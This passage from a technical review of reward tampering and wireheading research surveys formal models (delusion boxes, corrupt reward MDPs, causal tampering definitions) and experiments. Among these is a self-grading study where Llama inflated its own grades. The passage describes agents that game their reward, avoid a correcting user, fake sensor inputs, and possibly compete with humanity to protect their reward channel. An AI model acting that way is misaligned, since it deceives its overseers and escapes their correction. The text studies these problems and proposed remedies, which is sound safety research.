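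| Lose, sensor flips the sign | −1 (1/3) or +1 (2/3) | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | No | 1/3 |

Without the restriction, the agent prefers to lose with a sensor that always reports +1. A reward of +1 after a loss fits only the second utility function, so the agent would conclude that the judge wanted it to lose. Everitt and Hutter prove that the unrestricted agent always assigns actions the same values as an ordinary reward maximiser.

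With the restriction, B(r | s) equals C(r | s), so one can be substituted for the other in the formula for V(a). Summing C(r | s) C(u | s, r) over all rewards gives the prior C(u). In other words, the agent can't expect an allowed action to shift its beliefs about the utility function in any particular direction. The value becomes

V(a) = Σ_(s,u) B(s | a) C(u) u(s).

The formula no longer includes the observed reward. The agent evaluates a loss as 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3 and chooses the neutral position.

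Everitt and Hutter write that flipping the sign, or always reporting 0, is also consistency-preserving in this example. By their own definition, this is true in the neutral position but not after a loss. Losing with a flipped sign has a value of 1/3, so an agent allowed to do this would lose on purpose. The theorem is unaffected because it covers only actions that meet the definition.

The derivation uses nothing beyond that definition. The paper's other assumptions support the steps around it:

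| Assumption | What it supports | What could go wrong in the chess game |
|---|---|---|
| B and C agree in every state with an honest sensor | Honest actions are allowed | B and C disagree about an honest win, so the agent may not try to win |
| At least one action is consistency-preserving | The agent has something to choose from | The agent has no permitted move |
| Delusion happens only if the agent deliberately causes it | The agent can learn u* from the observed reward | A loose wire reports +1 after a loss, and the agent learns that losing is good |
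| The agent takes one action and receives one reward | V(a) covers the whole interaction | A real game has many moves, which the theorem doesn't cover |

If the first assumption holds and some action is certain to leave the sensor honest, the second follows automatically.

The third matters more than its wording suggests, because the theorem shows only that the agent gains nothing from an allowed delusion, not that it loses anything. In the neutral position, a sensor that always reports 0 is as good as an accurate one. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the agent might delude itself inadvertently, or that someone else might tamper with its sensor. They reply that self-delusion usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent has no reason to make if it gains nothing.

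They also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, each pairing one of five inner states with one of four delusion functions. The reward maximiser always chose the delusion that reported the maximum reward of 3. The restricted agent chose only consistency-preserving actions, and under most settings these all left the sensor accurate. Constructing C from B required two states known to be free of delusion. How to specify a suitable C in general remains an open question.

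### Hibbard's argument and the condition it needs

Everitt and Hutter claim only that their agent avoids wireheading in the same sense as an agent with a utility function over states. Their result therefore depends on Hibbard's argument that such agents don't delude themselves.

Hibbard's agent has to learn the model from which it calculates utility. In one of his examples, a variable that the agent can observe directly takes a new random value every four steps. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its last guess matches the variable. If it watches the variable, it guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. It could instead write its own observations, but it would then lose track of the variable and average only 0.5, so it keeps watching. If its utility depended on the observation rather than the variable, it could make each observation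 match its guess and score 1 every time.

The example works because the agent needs information from its observations. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate. He also says that his approach won't work in every environment, because the designer's description of what matters has to match something in the model the agent learns. If the robot's model contains nothing that matches "dirt on the floor", its utility function has nothing to evaluate.

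In an appendix to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter identify a further condition. They divide the state into an inner state š, such as the position on the chessboard, and the delusion function d_s. A utility function is safe from what they call direct wireheading if it ignores the delusion function:

u(š, d_s) = u(š, identity) for every š and every d_s

The expected utility of an action then depends only on the inner states it leads to. If a delusion can change the utility by at most ε, the agent can gain at most ε from it.

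Utility over states isn't enough without this condition. Let u'(s) be the judge's score for a position, and define u(s) = d_s(u'(s)). This is a function of the state because d_s is part of the state, but it gives a lost game the maximum utility if the sensor always reports 1. Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his utility functions differ in spirit from the ones that meet their condition, though Everitt and Hutter think a similar argument applies to both. His examples seem to satisfy their condition, because the utility depends on a guess and a variable in the world, and the agent's control over its observations changes neither.

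A delusion function creates a problem for an agent that learns its utility function. If the agent's candidates include u(s) = d_s(u'(s)), where d_s is the delusion function and u' is the true utility function, the observed reward will always fit this candidate, whether or not the sensor is accurate. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* reaches a similar conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations. Such an agent may decide that its designers were pleased by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such candidates may have too little prior probability to matter. Whether they do depends on the prior, which experience can't correct if the true utility function and the deluded candidate always predict the same reward.

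### Can a dualistic agent wirehead?

Ring and Orseau's first agent cannot be modified, so it is dualistic in Wyeth and Hutter's sense, meaning that nothing in the environment overwrites the agent's policy. It also wireheads as soon as it is confident enough that the delusion box exists.

This appears to contradict Majha and colleagues, who hold that agents that act only on the state, such as the dualistic AIXI, do not wirehead. But AIXI is a special case of Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser.

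Whether there is a real conflict depends on whether the box counts as part of the state. Suppose the robot earns 0.8 by cleaning and 1 by programming the box.

| | The box is part of the state | The box is an observation function with its own node |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows from the action | To the state only | To the state and the observation function |
| Type of agent under Definition 1 | Dualistic | Partially embedded |
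| Optimal policies without the unintended arrow | No such arrow to remove | {clean} |
| Optimal policies with the unintended arrow | – | {program the box} |
| Is the robot wireheading? | No | Yes |

The robot does the same thing and receives the same percepts in both columns. In the second column, the dualistic robot's behavior also depends on the assumption that the box starts with the identity function. If we remove the arrow to the box, the box keeps that function, so the robot sees unaltered rewards and cleans.

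Papers differ on whether the delusion function belongs to the state or the observation. Everitt and Hutter explicitly put it in the state in 2016, but their 2018 report gives the delusion box as an example of corrupted observation. In that report, they mention Hutter's suggestion that the state should describe the position of every atom in the universe, which would include the box. However, they mostly treat the observation as the part of the world that directly affects the information in the agent's sensors, which would put the box in the observation. Majha and colleagues adopt much the same loose interpretation and call the boundary between state and observation a difficult modelling choice.

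Majha and colleagues' definitions are consistent if the delusion box is on the observation side. The first delusion-box agent is then partially embedded, so it isn't a dualistic agent that wireheads. But AIXI is then not dualistic in every environment. Majha and colleagues say that AIXI cannot influence the observation or reward nodes, which is false in any environment that contains a delusion box, and AIXI's hypotheses include all computable environments. The label "dualistic" therefore has to describe an agent in a particular environment, not an agent by itself.

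The blue tile in the gridworld experiments has the same ambiguity. Aslanides describes it as letting the agent modify its own sensors, whereas Majha and colleagues say it replaces the environment's subroutine for generating percepts. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, places the delusion box closer to the agent, where it filters data before the data enters the memory the agent uses to calculate utility. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* treats setting the reward register as a problem only for embedded agents, but accepts that problems caused by partial observation can also affect other agents, and a box that writes a 1 over the reward could belong in either category.

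One way to avoid the conflict is to define dualism and wireheading separately. An agent would be dualistic if nothing can overwrite its policy, and it would wirehead if it gains by changing d_s. Ring and Orseau's first agent would then be dualistic and would wirehead, and moving d_s into the state would not change that. But this approach requires an environment with an identifiable delusion function. The scrubbing and forging programs have identical percepts, but only the forging program has anything that could count as a delusion function.

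## Corrupt reward decision processes and what observed rewards cannot settle

A modeller can make sure that every environment has something like a delusion function by writing one into the definition. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, do this for Markov decision processes. Their corrupt reward MDP, or CRMDP, has a finite set of states, with the usual actions and transition probabilities, and adds two things:

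- an intended reward R*(s) between 0 and 1 for every state s
- a corruption function C, which turns the intended reward into the observed reward: R̂(s) = C_s(R*(s))

Where the sensor works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. There, C_s returns 1 whatever the intended reward is. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less intended reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment and follows the best policy.

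This model meets two of the requirements for a well-defined account. It includes both intended and observed rewards, and it specifies which states are corrupt, namely those where C_s changes some rewards.

### What the model takes for granted

The agent chooses its actions from a history of states, actions and observed rewards, so it sees the state without corruption. The robot in the shower correctly observes that it is in the shower, and only its observed reward is wrong. A robot that holds a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera doesn't fit this description, because it may be wrong about the floor as well. If the modeller defined the state as the camera image, the intended reward would no longer be a function of the state, because a clean floor and a photograph of one produce the same image.

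The corruption function C is also fixed, so the agent can't change it and can only move to a state where it behaves differently. The modeller therefore has to represent an overwritten memory cell as part of the state. If the floor can be in ten conditions and the cell can be intact or overwritten, there are twenty states, and ten of them are corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues note that one could equivalently specify R* and R̂ and leave C implicit. That is true for calculating regret, but leaving C implicit can change whether a state counts as corrupt. Suppose the robot jams its sensor at 1 while the floor is spotless and the intended reward is also 1. The state is corrupt according to C, which would return 1 for a filthy floor too, but comparing only the two rewards shows no corruption because they are equal.

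### The boat race as corruption

The paper aims to treat misspecified rewards, sensor errors, hijacked reward channels and other failures as one problem. In its first example, a boat circles a lagoon instead of racing. The corruption function raises the observed reward on the loop, where the intended reward is 0.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing has an intended and observed reward of 0.6, while circling has an intended reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1. If we rename "racing" to "cleaning" and "circling" to "memory cell overwritten", the same numbers describe the wireheading robot, even though the boat tampered with nothing. The corruption function C records that a reward is wrong but not how it came to be wrong, so a sensor that the robot sabotaged and one that rusted are equally corrupt. A sensor that shows 0 where the intended reward is 1 is also corrupt, although no agent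 would seek it out for the reward.

The definition is therefore too broad to define wireheading. It is better suited to studying what an agent can learn about its intended reward.

### An environment and its mirror image

If any kind of corruption is possible, an agent can learn nothing about the intended reward from the rewards it observes. Everitt and colleagues consider a class of environments that includes every intended reward function and every corruption function, with rewards on an evenly spaced scale from 0 to 1. They prove that any policy's worst-case regret in this class is at least half that of the worst policy. They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results in optimisation.

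The proof pairs each environment μ with a mirror image μ⁻, which has the same transitions but different reward and corruption functions:

R*⁻(s) = 1 − R*(s)

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

The two changes cancel, because the observed reward in the mirror image is C_s(1 − (1 − R*(s))) = C_s(R*(s)). Any policy therefore produces each observed history with the same probability in both environments. But the intended rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at each step, so a policy that earns a total intended reward of G over t steps in μ earns t − G in the mirror image.

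Let M and m be the highest and lowest intended returns any policy could get in μ. The policy's regret in μ is M − G. In the mirror image, the best possible return is t − m, so the policy's regret there is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. Choosing the μ with the largest gap between M and m gives the theorem.

The following example is not in the paper. A robot can spend each of ten steps in the kitchen or the shower, and it observes a reward of 1 in both. In μ, the kitchen's intended reward is also 1, but the shower's intended reward is 0 and its sensor is stuck at 1. In the mirror image, the shower's intended reward is 1, so its stuck sensor happens to be correct, but the kitchen's intended reward is 0 and its sensor inverts that to 1.

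| Policy | Intended return in μ | Intended return in the mirror image | Regret in μ | Regret in the mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always kitchen | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Seven steps in the kitchen | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Five steps in each room | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always shower | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The intended returns in each row add up to ten, and every policy risks a regret of at least five. Exploring first doesn't help, because the robot observes a 1 everywhere in both environments. (The paper's definition of regret also counts the reward in the starting state, which its proof leaves out. Including it would make the returns add up to eleven, but the regrets would stay the same because no policy can affect that reward.)

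### A verdict that nobody can learn

In both environments, the definition determines whether the robot is wireheading, and a designer who knows how water affects the wiring can apply it. The robot can't, however long it explores, and neither can an auditor who has only a log of the robot's states and observed rewards. The theorem is only about what an agent can learn, so it counts against any plan to let an agent discover its intended reward from observed rewards alone, but not against the definition.

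The scrubbing and forging programs raised a similar problem because they also produced identical percepts. But the model had no intended reward, so there was no way to calculate the loss from confusing them.

The theorem covers only the worst case, so prior knowledge can still help. If the robot starts 90% confident that it is in μ and 10% confident that it is in the mirror image, staying in the kitchen has an expected regret of only 1. But experience will never change those percentages, so the robot depends entirely on whoever chose them to get them right.

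### Limited corruption and easy environments

Everitt and colleagues then restrict the class of environments. Their limited-corruption assumption is that some states are known to be safe and at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They add three conditions that make an environment easy. The examples in the last column are not from the paper.

| Assumption | What it rules out | Example of an excluded case |
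|---|---|---|
| Certain states are safe | Corruption in those states | A fault that travels with the robot into the designer's lab |
| At most q risky states are corrupt | Widespread corruption | A sensor that reads 0.01 too high everywhere |
| The agent can get from any state to any other | Traps | A memory cell that the robot can overwrite but never restore |
| Some action keeps the agent in its current state | Tasks that force it to keep moving | A robot on a conveyor belt |
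| For every δ, at most a share δ of the risky states has an intended reward below δ | A single good state hidden among worthless ones | A house where only one of a hundred risky states is worth anything |

Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough for the robot with two rooms, because even if at most one room is corrupt, it could be either one. If the designer guarantees that the kitchen is safe, the robot can stay there without regret. But suppose the safe kitchen's reward is only 0.5. The shower's observed reward of 1 may still be genuine or worthless, so a robot that always chooses the same room risks a regret of 5 over ten steps. Dividing its time equally between the rooms reduces the worst-case regret to 2.5.

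The limit also counts corrupt states regardless of how large their errors are. The sensor that reads 0.01 too high is nearly harmless, but it corrupts every state where it changes the reading. Everitt and colleagues considered limiting the size of the errors instead, but this would exclude all their examples, in which a state with little or no intended reward can have a high observed reward. The number of corrupt states also depends on how the modeller describes the world. The overwritten memory cell looks like a single fault, but it made ten of the twenty states corrupt.

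"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" concedes that an agent usually can't stay in whichever state it chooses, except in toy problems. The paper assumes that it can, partly because this strengthens the next result, which is that two Bayesian agents can do badly even when everything in the table holds. The "RL agent" maximises expected observed reward. The "CR agent" maximises expected intended reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence.

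A robot can go to any of ten risky states and stay there. Their observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two of the states are corrupt. If the robot settles in the state that shows 1.0, all the rewards may be genuine, or this state may really be worth 0.1 and the state that shows 0.1 may really be worth 1.0. Both explanations fit everything the robot will ever observe. If the second is true, the robot gets 0.1 per step instead of 1.0, and its average regret approaches 0.9. In general, the limit is 1 − 1/n for n risky states.

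The RL agent fails because it maximizes observed reward. The CR agent doesn't, but once it has visited every state, its prior makes one state look best, and that state may be corrupt. This holds for almost every prior; the exceptions are some very even priors that leave states tied. So removing an agent's incentive to seek corrupt reward doesn't protect it if it can't identify which rewards are corrupt.

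A quantilising agent can reduce the damage by choosing at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, then staying in the one it picks. With the threshold from the paper's theorem, about 0.55, the robot chooses among the five states with an observed reward of 0.6 or more. Their intended rewards are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, so its expected regret is 0.38 per step instead of 0.9. The theorem guarantees an average regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(q/n))², where n is now the total number of states. This bound is about 0.06 if one state in a thousand is corrupt, but 0.91 if half of them are, as with the overwritten memory cell.

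### Judging a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so its only evidence about a corrupt state's reward comes from that state. Everitt and colleagues weaken this restriction with decoupled feedback, which lets the agent receive information in one state about the reward of another. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen about the reward for standing in the shower.

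"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn every intended reward in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where at most q states are corrupt. The CR agent's average regret then goes to zero. The second condition works because at most q of the more than 2q reports are wrong, so the majority is right. Suppose the report from the kitchen gives the shower a reward of 0 and the report from the shower gives it a reward of 1. If one room may be corrupt, the robot can't tell which report to believe. With a third report from the hall, it can accept the value that two of the three reports share.

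Some sources of feedback meet this condition more easily than others. A supervisor can evaluate any situation while the agent is safely in the lab, and stories can describe almost any state to an agent in almost any other. An agent that infers its goal by watching a supervisor act learns mainly about states it could reach soon. Everitt and colleagues construct a case where such an agent always misreads the supervisor in one state, concludes that the supervisor wants to be there, and has the maximum regret.

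Decoupled feedback works only if the error depends on the state the agent is in, not on the state being evaluated. The short circuit in the shower meets this condition, so decoupled feedback can expose it. The boat's scoring program would overvalue the loop in the lagoon from every point on the course. Every observation of the loop's reward would therefore have the same error, and decoupled feedback couldn't expose it. The original definition treats both rewards as corrupt without making this distinction.

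### Rival hypotheses about what reward measures

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, considers an agent that has to infer what its reward depends on. Cohen and Hutter explained the argument in an article that The Decoder republished. In their example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The number is always accurate, so the boat's problem does not arise. Cohen says in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, that he deliberately assumes away any difficulty in measuring how good the world is.

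The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a 1 written on it between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.6 and the agent gets a reward of 1, it can reject the hypothesis that reward follows the box. From then on, it tries to control what the camera sees.

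No policy could distinguish the mirror-image environments, but this experiment does distinguish the hypotheses. It always favours the camera hypothesis because the agent only receives what the camera reads. The agent could still believe that its designers care about the box and that the paper corrupts their message. But that belief is about the intended reward, so an agent that maximises the reward it receives would not use it.

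The argument in the article depends on several assumptions about the agent and its environment:

- The agent has to learn how its actions affect its rewards, because nobody can give it a complete model of the world.
- It plans its actions to maximise reward over the long term.
- It has no strong innate conviction about details such as whether reward follows the box or the camera, so it takes both hypotheses seriously.
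- It tests them if it can do so without risking much reward.
- It can intervene in its own feedback, in this case by changing what the camera sees.

A strong prior belief in the box would protect the agent only if it lost a lot of reward by testing. With the paper, it loses nothing, since it expects at least 0.6 either way. As an invented example, suppose testing loses 0.1 in reward and success would bring an extra 0.4 on each of ten steps. The test is then worthwhile if the camera hypothesis has a probability above 0.1/4, or 2.5%. Sealing the camera would prevent the test.

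Cohen and Hutter also argue that such an agent would compete with humanity for energy to protect its camera. This further assumes that an agent could gain that much power and that it would beat humans in a direct contest. One possible remedy is the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). It plans for the worst case among its most probable models and therefore tends to avoid novel actions, though the proofs assume that the true environment is among the models it considers.

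### Two experiments with a separate task score

An experimenter can get around the agent's ignorance by keeping a score that the agent can't alter. Africa and Ting did this in their self-grading experiment, which covered news summaries, film reviews and single-digit arithmetic, with 500 rounds per run. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In the "honest" condition, the model's grade had no effect. In a control condition, the model gave no grade and an external score was its reward.

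Llama's accuracy on summaries was about 0.20 in the control condition and 0.05 when it set its own reward. In the selfgrade condition, grade inflation was only about 0.20 for film reviews but 0.92 for summaries. When the grade had no effect on the reward, inflation was near zero or negative for both film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive in ambiguous tasks, where an honest attempt is less certain to earn a reward.

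They supplied the intended reward by construction. This is uncontroversial for arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong. For summaries they used ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score badly. Summarization, the task with the weakest measure of success, also showed the largest inflation. The comparison between the honest and selfgrade conditions is more reliable than the absolute figures because both conditions used the same measure.

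The experiment also shows how easily the limited-corruption assumption can fail. We can model the experiment as a CRMDP in which each state consists of a prompt, an answer and a grade. If grades come in steps of 0.1, ten of the eleven possible grades for an arithmetic answer give the wrong reward.

In Metoyer's experiment, the total internal reward can't exceed 0.75 because of how it is calculated from the agent's needs. The three needs each start at 0.5, and the agent's "drive" D is the sum of their squares, initially 0.75. The internal reward at each step is the fall in drive, D_t − D_(t+1). Over an episode, these rewards add up to D_0 − D_T, where T is the last step, and D_T can't be negative. Pressing the reset button at the start earns the full 0.75, but later presses only recover the reward the agent has lost as its needs grew back. At the slower growth rate, sixteen steps without relief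 raise each need from 0 to 0.1 and reduce the total reward by 0.03, which the next press restores.

The table shows in how many of 20 training runs the agent learned to solve the task. Normalisation means rescaling, within each training batch, the agent's estimates of how good its actions were. KeyCorridor is a second task, in which the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball.

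| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door | 1/160 | On | 20 | 1 |
| Key and door | 1/160 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | On | 11 | 1 |
| Key and door | 1/40 | Off | 20 | 0 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 | 0 |

With normalisation on, agents that received only the task reward solved the key-and-door task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding an internal reward that the agent could satisfy by itself was therefore worse than adding no internal reward.

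Metoyer's design kept the task reward separate from the internal reward and specified which action was tampering. The agents received the full task reward as part of their total reward. Unlike the robot with two rooms, they could have learned the intended behaviour from observed rewards. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected 93–96% of the 0.75 limit, while the best routes to the goal that Metoyer checked were worth at least 1.46 in total. Metoyer suggests that the frequent relief from the button drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but did not test this.

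If the task reward is the intended one, a CRMDP would treat the internal reward for picking up the key as corruption, just like the reward for pressing the button. Metoyer's records distinguish the two, but counting button presses doesn't show that an agent learned to tamper. In the key-and-door task, the agents in all 80 runs with the button pressed it more than five times per episode, but a policy that chose among its seven actions at random would press it about 91 times in a full-length episode. At the slower growth rate, the trained agents pressed it on 6% to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected by chance, and their choices were still close to random overall. Metoyer therefore considers it safer to say that the agents failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper.

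## Causal definitions of reward tampering and their assumptions

A corruption function does not distinguish a rusted sensor from a sabotaged one. To tell them apart, a definition has to include how the agent changed its reward. Everitt and colleagues include this in "Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" (2019, revised 2021), where they build their definitions by extending an ordinary Markov decision process.

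### What a decision process already assumes

The paper argues that the ordinary model's assumptions roughly match our intuitive picture of agents and the universe. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Assumption | Reason for accepting it | How a cleaning robot could break it |
|---|---|---|
| The world has time steps | Short enough steps should make little difference | It overwrites its memory cell and restores it between two steps |
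| Each step has a well-defined state and action | The state can be as detailed as the deployment requires | It kicks a cable while turning, and the model has no action for this |
| The agent can freely select its actions | Humans, animals and robots seem essentially free to do so | A supervisor overrides its motors |
| The next state depends only on the current state and action | None given separately | Its dust bag fills up, but the state records only the floor |
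| Transition probabilities stay the same over time | People usually assume that the laws of physics do | Its brushes wear out, and the state doesn't record the wear |

A more detailed state would fix the last two cases. Everitt and colleagues also assume finite episodes and finite sets of states, actions and rewards, mainly to simplify the mathematics.

The ordinary model also assumes that the designer can assign a reward to each state so that an agent completes the task by maximising the rewards it receives. They reject this assumption, which may be false if the agent can interfere with those rewards.

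### Tampering with the reward function

For function tampering, the paper adds the intended parameter Θ_* and the implemented parameter Θ_t to the decision process, together with:

- a distribution P(Θ_(t+1) | Θ_t, Θ_*, S_t, A_t), which describes how the agent and the user change the implemented function
- a set of intended conditions, represented by a subset of all state-action pairs

The user assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the intended conditions will hold, and hopes that if they do, the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one. The agent tampers if it influences the implemented reward function by causing one of these conditions to fail.

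The definition counts an act as tampering only if it influences the reward program and a condition fails. A robot that shows its owner a badly cleaned corner may prompt the owner to improve the reward program, but no condition has failed. If the robot enters a forbidden cupboard that turns out to be empty, a condition has failed, but the reward program stays the same. Because the definition doesn't mention motives, a robot that knocks the reward computer off its shelf while vacuuming may well be tampering. The definition also applies to particular acts, unlike any of Majha and colleagues' five definitions.

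### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's example is a gridworld with one diamond, two rocks, a goal area and a tile for the user. The agent pushes an object by walking into it. Two more tiles hold the reward parameters for rocks and diamonds, and each parameter is either −1 or +1. Stepping on one of these tiles flips its sign. Visiting the user sets the rock parameter to −1 and the diamond parameter to +1, which are the intended values. The observed reward at each step is

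R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The parameters start out reversed, so the agent initially gets +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The two intended conditions are that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the parameter tiles.

The rewards in this table follow from the formula. They are the rewards per step once the objects are in place, provided the goal area has room for all three.

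| Plan | Rock, diamond parameters | Observed reward | Intended reward | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, deliver the diamond | −1, +1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Avoid the user, deliver both rocks | +1, −1 | 2 | −2 | User |
| Visit the user, flip the rock tile, deliver everything | +1, +1 | 3 | −1 | Tiles |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond tile, deliver everything | +1, +1 | 3 | −1 | Both |
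| Avoid the user, flip both tiles, deliver the diamond | −1, +1 | 1 | 1 | Both |

With both parameters at +1, the observed reward rises from 1 to 3. The intended reward falls from 1 to −1, because the agent has delivered two rocks along with the diamond. An ordinary reward maximiser will do this if the episode is long enough for the higher observed reward to make up for the extra moves.

An agent that follows the second plan never touches the reward function, but it still tampers because it avoids a user who would have corrected it.

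The last plan is harder to accept as tampering. The agent flips both tiles and produces exactly the reward function the user wanted, but it breaks both conditions in doing so. Majha and colleagues' definition had the same problem with a robot that repairs its camera. A designer could defend the verdict by arguing that a blanket ban is sensible, because an agent with access to the tiles can get 3 by setting them wrongly and only 1 by setting them correctly. That is a good reason for the rule, but it doesn't show that this particular act did any harm.

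### Why the ordinary model can't settle the matter

Everitt and colleagues say that a standard decision process can't determine whether an agent is tampering with its reward function, and converting the grid back into one shows why. If we combine the grid and the two parameters into a larger state X = (S, Θ), we can define a single fixed reward function r(X) = R(S; Θ). The agent has the same moves, rewards and optimal policy as before.

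The model no longer contains the information on which the verdict of reward tampering depended. It doesn't mark any part of X as a reward function, and it includes no intended reward and no conditions to break. The same model would describe a video game in which stepping on a power-up tile makes rocks valuable, and a player who stepped on the tile and then collected everything would be playing the game well.

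### A picture in front of the camera

For input tampering, the reward function takes only an observation as input, O_t = O(S_t; Θ^O_t), where the parameter Θ^O_t describes how the observation depends on task-relevant features of the world. The agent tampers with its input if it moves this parameter outside an intended range of variation. The definition needs a range because some variation is harmless. For example, the relation between the floor and the camera image changes when a robot turns its head.

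In the paper's second grid, the agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a certain tile, the agent can add a fake diamond that stays in its view as it moves. The grid contains one real diamond, and delivering it to the goal area yields a reward of 1. An agent that adds four fakes and then looks at the goal area can get up to 4 without delivering anything.

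The words "that matter to the task" are essential here. Suppose a robot may hang a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera:

| Floor | Photograph | Camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No | Clean |
| Dirty | No | Dirty |
| Clean | Yes | Clean |
| Dirty | Yes | Clean |

If the state includes the photograph, the rule that the camera shows whatever is in front of it covers all four rows. Hanging the photograph changes the state but not this rule, so it does not count as tampering under a definition based on the full state. It does change the relation between the image and the floor, since the image matched the floor before and now always shows a clean one.

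Everitt and colleagues define this relation, somewhat loosely, by how intervening on a task-relevant feature would affect the input. If someone spills coffee on the floor behind the photograph, the image stays the same. Africa and Ting define manipulation relative to the full next state, so their definition misses the photograph for the same reason it missed the tape on the lens.

But spilled coffee also leaves the image unchanged when the robot is facing a wall, so the designer has to supply a range that separates the wall from the photograph. It may be unclear whether a robot that switches off the lights to save power is still within that range.

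Pressing Metoyer's reset button changes the agent's needs, which are the input to its internal reward formula. The formula stays the same, so this isn't function tampering. If the needs are supposed to track progress on the task, pressing the button is input tampering because it breaks that relation. If the agent is simply supposed to keep its needs low, the button is an easy way to satisfy a badly chosen reward. Metoyer calls the button wireheading, but we can't classify it under the causal definition until we specify what the needs are meant to measure.

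*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) applies the category of input tampering to two small test cases about an agent trained to care for others, one with a falsified report and one with a hidden observation. Its guarantee about the agent's behaviour also assumes that the agent's decision depends on the raw input only through a description of the roles involved. The paper leaves open whether a large model forms such a description internally. If it doesn't, the designer of a language model would have trouble identifying which relation an input tamperer has changed.

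### Optimising the current reward function

The definitions identify tampering but don't prevent it. The paper's main remedy for function tampering is to change what the agent maximises at step k:

- **Standard agent:** R(S_(k+1); Θ_(k+1)) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)
- **Current-reward-function agent:** R(S_(k+1); Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

The second agent uses its present reward function to score its whole future. Earlier work called this simulation optimisation, and Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The agent might do better if Θ_k were different, but Θ_k is already fixed when it acts.

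The agent's behaviour then depends on what it expects of its later self. A *considering* agent expects its later self to follow whatever reward function is in place by then, like the realistic agent in the earlier model of self-modification. An *ignoring* agent plans as if it would keep using its present function. (The paper's full terms are "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time inconsistency.)

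On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the considering agent keeps its initial reward function, which rewards rocks. It avoids the user and the tiles and delivers both rocks, for an intended reward of −2, which is worse than the standard agent's −1. Avoiding the user also counts as tampering under the paper's definition. The paper claims only that such an agent has no reason to influence its reward function except to preserve it.

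The ignoring agent neither seeks nor avoids correction, so its success depends partly on the layout. The user is directly below the agent's starting position and a wall blocks the way to the right, so the shortest route to the objects passes over the user's tile. The agent takes this route, gets corrected and delivers the diamond. If the user were in a distant corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would deliver the rocks.

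In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment with an earlier version of the grid, where the agent could push around words that describe the reward, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The initial description correctly rewarded diamonds, but there were more rocks, so an agent could get more reward by changing the description to reward rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to do this. The current-reward-function agent learned one set of value estimates for rocks and another for diamonds, and the current description determined which set it used. It collected less reward than the standard agent but did much better at the actual task. The designers had to tell this agent which tiles described the reward function and how to read them.

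This makes the remedy harder to apply to inputs. A reward function takes a string of bits, so an agent can query it about imagined situations. The relation between the floor and the camera image is much harder to query because it takes a state of the world as its input.

To address input tampering, the paper recommends Hibbard's idea of basing rewards on the agent's beliefs, but the reward function must be able to decode those beliefs. Suppose one predictive model represents 90% confidence in state 1, rather than state 2, as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour when used with the second.

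The paper also describes a *direct learning* agent, which seeks correction because it treats Θ_* as unknown and the user's feedback as evidence about it. If it knows that the user is reliable, it visits the user as soon as possible and then delivers the diamond. However, it could also interrogate the user by force to get information. The designer has to specify how probable each piece of feedback is under each possible Θ_*, because the agent never observes Θ_* and so can't learn these probabilities from data.

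### Three assumptions behind the remedy

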